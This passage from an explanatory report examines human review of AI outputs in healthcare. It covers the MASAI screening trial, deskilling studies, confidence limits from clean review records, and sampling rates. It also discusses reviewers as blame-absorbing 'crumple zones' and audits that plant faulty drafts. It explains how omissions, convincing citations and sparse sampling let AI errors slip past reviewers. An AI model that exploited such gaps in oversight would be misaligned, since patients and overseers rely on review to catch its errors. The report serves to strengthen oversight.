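A doctor supervised all three groups, so that comparison shows that AI can prepare a case well for a reviewer, but not how much the reviewer added. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who were not working in their usual way. Their picture of the review screen includes a real draft that never mentioned that the patient might need hospital care. An omission like that is harder to notice than a wrong statement, because the reviewer sees nothing to disagree with.

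### Putting the reviewers where the risk is

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial of 105,934 women, AI gave the mammograms of about half the women a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

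The main outcome was interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that the radiologists missed. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, and 98.5 per cent of healthy women in each group got a correct all-clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that screening in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading work. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and had too few participants to prove that it was better.

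MASAI is probably the best evidence that a health system can safely reduce human review, but it doesn't support eliminating review, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. It also covered a single, well-defined task with a known outcome, since most missed cancers are eventually diagnosed, whereas a chatbot's poor advice to a lonely client may go unnoticed.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

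A Polish study of colonoscopy published in 2025 seemed to confirm Froomkin and colleagues' fear that doctors who rely on machines lose their skill. It compared 795 examinations done before doctors began using AI to spot growths with 648 done afterwards, all without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. The researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. They did not assign patients at random, so some other change between the two periods may explain the drop.

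A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced ones found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the inexperienced ones, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment, neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before.

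These results don't rule out a real decline. For the experienced endoscopists, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, and three of the seven inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth. An editorial on other research, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, is reassuring too. On present evidence, deskilling is a risk, and a hospital can check for it by having its doctors do some of their work without AI and recording how well they do.

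### What a clean record proves

Regulators often loosen review once it has found few problems. Utah's first prescribing pilot, for instance, requires 250 fully reviewed renewals in each group of medicines before moving on. If reviewers find no serious error in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because the chance of a clean record at that rate is (1 − 0.012)^250, or about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit, which for 100 clean cases is 3 per cent.

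A rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 120 serious errors in the next 10,000 outputs. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that.

The calculation assumes that the developer doesn't change the system, that future cases resemble the reviewed ones, and that errors are independent. Software errors often aren't independent, because the same flaw affects every patient of a certain kind. If none of the 250 patients had failing kidneys, the clean record is no evidence that the system is safe for people who do. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never misses a serious error. If the reviewer catches only half, the limit doubles to 2.4 per cent.

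Sampling finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI makes one serious error in every 1,000 outputs and a doctor reviews a random tenth of the outputs. On average, the doctor will find the first serious error after reading 1,000 outputs, when the AI has produced 10,000 and made about ten serious errors. There is a 37 per cent chance that the doctor will still have seen none after the AI has produced 10,000 outputs. If the doctor notices only half of the serious errors in the outputs they read, the AI will produce 20,000 outputs on average, with about 20 serious errors, before the doctor notices one.

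A firm can find more serious errors in the same review hours by choosing which outputs to check, as the Swedish radiologists did. If the tenth of outputs with the highest risk scores contains eight out of ten serious errors, a doctor who reads that tenth will see eight of them, compared with about one in a random tenth. But the score will miss errors that look routine, so the firm still needs to check a small random sample.

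### The reviewer as crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because of automation.

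A doctor paid to approve hundreds of AI messages a day is in a comparable position. Her name satisfies the regulator and gives the patient someone to sue, but she did not choose the system, see its error rate or set her own workload. She can't easily pass the blame back either. The lawyers Olivia Osburn and Robert Botkin doubt that courts will accept "AI told me so" as a defence (*How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine*, Physicians Practice, 2026). The mock-jury experiments suggest that people judge a radiologist more harshly when the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong.

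The usual reply is that making a named professional responsible keeps a firm careful. A doctor whose licence is at risk has a reason to ask how often the system is wrong, to refuse an impossible workload and to resign if nobody listens. If no doctor will sign, the product may not be safe enough to use.

That reply is convincing only if the doctor can refuse to sign off and the firm suffers when she does. A company that can replace her within a week and leave her insurer to pay for errors gets protection from liability at little cost. Utah's agreement with Doctronic weakens the reply in another way. The state promised not to discipline a doctor who does no more than let their name be used on each prescription renewal, which keeps the doctor from becoming a scapegoat but also leaves them little reason to be careful.

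Blaming the reviewer is sometimes fair. The Butler Snow partner who added ChatGPT's citations could have looked them up in a few minutes and was under written instructions to do so. A hospital doctor who relied on VitalSign when it did not alert for a patient with sepsis, without knowing how many cases the system missed, had no comparable chance to catch the error.

### What makes a review real

Reviewers' time is the easiest thing to check. If properly reviewing a message takes three minutes, one reviewer can read 160 in an eight-hour day without a break. A company that sends 2,000 messages a day therefore needs 13 reviewers. If it employs two, most of its messages go out unread or barely read, and a licensing board could work that out from the staff rota.

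Reviewers also need information that does not come from the AI. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, when CORA gave a wrong answer, doctors who had started with the right one kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought CORA's sources didn't support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the sources did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a convincing citation can lead reviewers to abandon a correct answer. Explanations may not help either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when the system showed them visually what had influenced it. The patient's full record, the system's past error rate and input from a doctor who knows the patient are more useful, but Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their own doctor about a renewal.

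A reviewer who lacks the authority to reject an AI's work can't stop its errors. Neither can one who, like the drafter at Butler Snow, doesn't check what superiors add. Reviewers also need an alternative to approval. Google's supervising doctors could arrange a follow-up consultation, but a reviewer who must either approve a doubtful answer or leave the patient with none will be tempted to approve it.

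Finally, someone has to measure how often people and the AI disagree, and what happens next. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning. In the first month, treatment errors were 4 per cent lower with AI Consult, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then told each officer how they compared with colleagues and coached those who ignored warnings. Unresolved warnings fell from 35–40 per cent of visits to 20 per cent, and the reduction in treatment errors grew to 13 per cent. Penda had also improved the software during that first month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

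When a doctor rarely disagrees with an AI, the system may be excellent or the doctor may have stopped reading its output. A firm can find out which by planting errors, as the researchers did in Pakistan and as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A clinic could add two faulty drafts to every hundred and block them before they reach a patient. If a reviewer catches only half of the planted errors, the clinic should assume that about half of the real ones are getting through too. This estimate is fair only if some of the planted drafts leave out something important, such as a question about bruising that the AI should have asked.
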